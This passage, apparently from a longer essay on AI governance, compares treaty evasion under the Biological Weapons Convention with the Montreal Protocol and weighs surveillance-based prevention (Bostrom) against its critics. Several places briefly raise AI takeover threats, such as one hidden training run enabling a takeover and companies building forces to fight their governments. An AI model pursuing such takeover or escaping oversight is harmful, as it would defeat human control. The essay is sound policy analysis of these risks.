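Other plans fail because somebody secretly ignores them. The United States announced in 1969 that it was ending its biological weapons programme, and it soon destroyed its stocks. Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, records that American and Soviet negotiators removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspection from the British draft. Countries signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972.

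A few months earlier, at the end of 1971, the Soviet leadership had approved a large expansion of its own programme. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, some of them in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make weapons if a major war seemed likely, and together they could have produced thousands of tons within a year of the order.

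The convention came into force in March 1975, and the Soviet Union had violated it for more than fourteen years by the time the director of one of its laboratories defected to Britain in October 1989. He revealed a programme ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The programme continued after he exposed it. American and British officials raised the matter up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, and Mikhail Gorbachev denied the programme existed, although Politburo documents show he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised inspections of military sites, but Russian negotiators dragged out the talks until they ended in 1996. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote.

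Suspicion of a rival can give a country a reason to cheat. After 1969, American agencies used a double agent to tell the Soviets, falsely, that the United States still had a secret weapons programme. They stopped in mid-1971, before the treaty. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the deception hadn't affected the Soviet decision. It was still foolish to deceive the Soviets shortly before asking them to disarm.

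Inspections might not have solved the problem, because equipment and materials for ordinary medicine can also be used to make weapons. In 2001 the United States withdrew its support for a draft agreement on inspections. One reason, according to *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat*, was that the US thought the agreement would give the false impression that an international body could verify the ban effectively. In December 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, pointed out that the convention still has no way to verify compliance (*UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

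The convention still had some value. The United States had already decided to give up its weapons, so it didn't disarm because it trusted the treaty, and the treaty gave it firm grounds for demanding that the Soviets stop. A hidden stock of anthrax does little harm unless it leaks or somebody decides to use it, but a hidden AI project could cause a takeover without anyone having decided to, so the world might not get fourteen years to discover the violation.

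### Why the ozone treaty held

The Montreal Protocol shows that evasion is not inevitable. In 1987 governments agreed to halve their production and use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were damaging the ozone layer. In 1990 they agreed to phase out these chemicals by 2000, and in 1992 the richer countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

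The Montreal Protocol's design made its limits fairly easy to tighten. Scientific and technical panels report regularly to the members, who can speed up cuts for chemicals already on the list without each country ratifying a new treaty. The protocol is an adaptive plan that began as a modest fixed one. Its first limits were too weak to protect the ozone layer, but the treaty also created the institutions that later strengthened them.

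Some cheating did occur. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. Scientists could detect the cheating without permission to inspect factories because CFCs spread through the atmosphere and can be measured from other countries.

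It also helped that a few companies made most of the chemicals and could sell substitutes. The trade restrictions that Barrett and Dannenberg admire made countries lose more by staying outside. The Soviet Union, by contrast, could keep a secret arsenal without losing any benefit of the convention, as long as nobody could prove it had one.

A treaty on AI would fall between the two. The draft AI agreement limits large clusters of chips, which are like CFCs in that outsiders can detect signs of them. It also restricts research into better training methods, which is more like biology because a few people can do it in an ordinary building. A company that gives up frontier AI has no substitute that is clearly as profitable. Detection would also have to be much faster than it was for CFC-11. The ozone layer could tolerate several years of illegal emissions from a few factories, but one successful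 training run might be enough for a takeover.

In the illustrative example, a plan that fails 80 percent of the time is worth starting now only if the chance of a useful warning is below 20 percent. Someone who expects widespread evasion therefore has much less reason to start now, even if they agree that the danger is serious. But they also have less reason to trust a plan that starts after a warning. The same countries could evade either plan, so better verification makes both more useful.

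### The power to prevent a catastrophe

Preventing all evasion might require a frightening amount of power. When Bostrom set out his vulnerable world hypothesis in 2019, he compared inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn might also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it.

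Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city and couldn't be deterred, that would be 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. Punishing them afterwards would not save the cities, so governments would have to stop nearly all of them beforehand.

Bostrom describes a system that might do this, in which everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and AI would analyse the recordings as they arrived. An official would review anything the AI found suspicious and could send a drone or the police. He also argues for stronger global governance, because one country that refused to monitor its citizens could endanger all the others.

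He argues for preparing early because a system like this would take many years to build, but somebody might publish a recipe for mass destruction tomorrow and leave only days or hours to respond. Governments could build the system in advance and keep it mostly switched off, though he accepts that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would be dangerous in the wrong hands. He also thinks that building the system carefully in calm times might keep a frightened government from building a worse one in a crisis.

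Cremer and Kemp regard proposals of this kind as a major source of response risk. They argue that governments often use emergencies to expand their powers and then keep them. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and its provisions came to support a large surveillance network. The threat of nuclear war also led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where executives used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the disaster's size and severity. That result is suggestive, but a government that is coping badly for other reasons might also declare more emergency powers.

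Cremer and Kemp overstate Bostrom's position when they call universal surveillance his "preferred solution". He presents the vulnerable world hypothesis as one reason in favour of such powers and leaves open whether that reason outweighs the dangers. Still, his paper includes policy recommendations, and Cremer and Kemp are right that an aspiring autocrat could quote them without the qualifications.

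Critch and Tsimerman point out that any way of preventing human extinction requires the power to prevent it to exist somewhere, whether in one place or spread among many. Refusing to give that power to a government doesn't remove the need for it. In another of their scenarios, legislatures can't agree on how to regulate robotics companies, and the companies build forces strong enough to fight their own governments. One of the companies eventually releases a biological weapon. Critics who object that a prevention plan gives somebody power therefore also have to say who would hold that power without the plan, or accept that nobody could prevent the catastrophe.

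Cremer and Kemp's alternative, banning dangerous technology, is fairly close to a fixed plan. They ask why people so often dismiss such bans as unrealistic while taking worldwide surveillance seriously. As evidence that bans can work, they cite a 1976 convention against using environmental modification as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed further research. But Leitenberg notes that in 2012 Vladimir Putin listed "geophysical" weapons, which would violate that convention, among those Russia should develop. Cremer and Kemp also point out that armies, powerful states and very large companies are the most likely to create dangerous technology, and often control the means of surveillance themselves.

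For AI, this favours inspecting data centres and developers over watching the public. As long as training a dangerous model takes thousands of specialised chips, inspectors can leave ordinary people alone. But that will become harder if training methods keep improving. If people could eventually train or run a dangerous model on a home computer, a government would need something much closer to Bostrom's system to enforce the ban. A plan's risk of tyranny could therefore start small and grow, so whoever writes it should decide beforehand which powers to rule out permanently, even if that means some people will evade the ban.

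Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to deliberate about such choices and approve the policies. They argue that diverse groups solve problems better and that voters tend to restrain extreme measures, and they point out that democracies prevent famines. Famine is a fairly favourable example for their case, because voters can see hungry people and punish a government that ignores them. Voters can't punish a government after extinction, and they may never learn that a burdensome precaution worked. The stronger reason for democratic approval is that the public would bear both the danger and the burden of preventing it. Deliberation takes time, so it is much easier to arrange before a warning than after one.

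Democratic approval within one country may not reassure others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests that if the United States seemed likely to gain overwhelming power from AI, a rival might start a war to prevent this, even if the Americans did not intend to attack it. A public promise would probably not be enough, because the United States could gain far more by breaking it than it would lose in reputation. A future president might also have different aims, and gaining such power might change the current president's aims.

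The problem is easier if rivals are uncertain. Suppose a rival sees a 50 percent chance that such overwhelming power is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40 percent chance that it would then use it to destroy the rival. The overall chance of being destroyed is 10 percent. If restraint reduced the 40 percent to 10 percent, the overall chance would fall to 2.5 percent, which might be low enough to make war look like the worse choice. Patell and Guest consider several ways to achieve this, including rules about what AI systems may do and technical measures that would make such an attack difficult or impossible. Many of the stronger ones depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

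A plan that put one country in charge of stopping dangerous AI would face the same suspicion, because that country could secretly keep the best systems for itself. The draft AI agreement avoids this by requiring the United States and China to act together, but that also lets either of them block action against itself.
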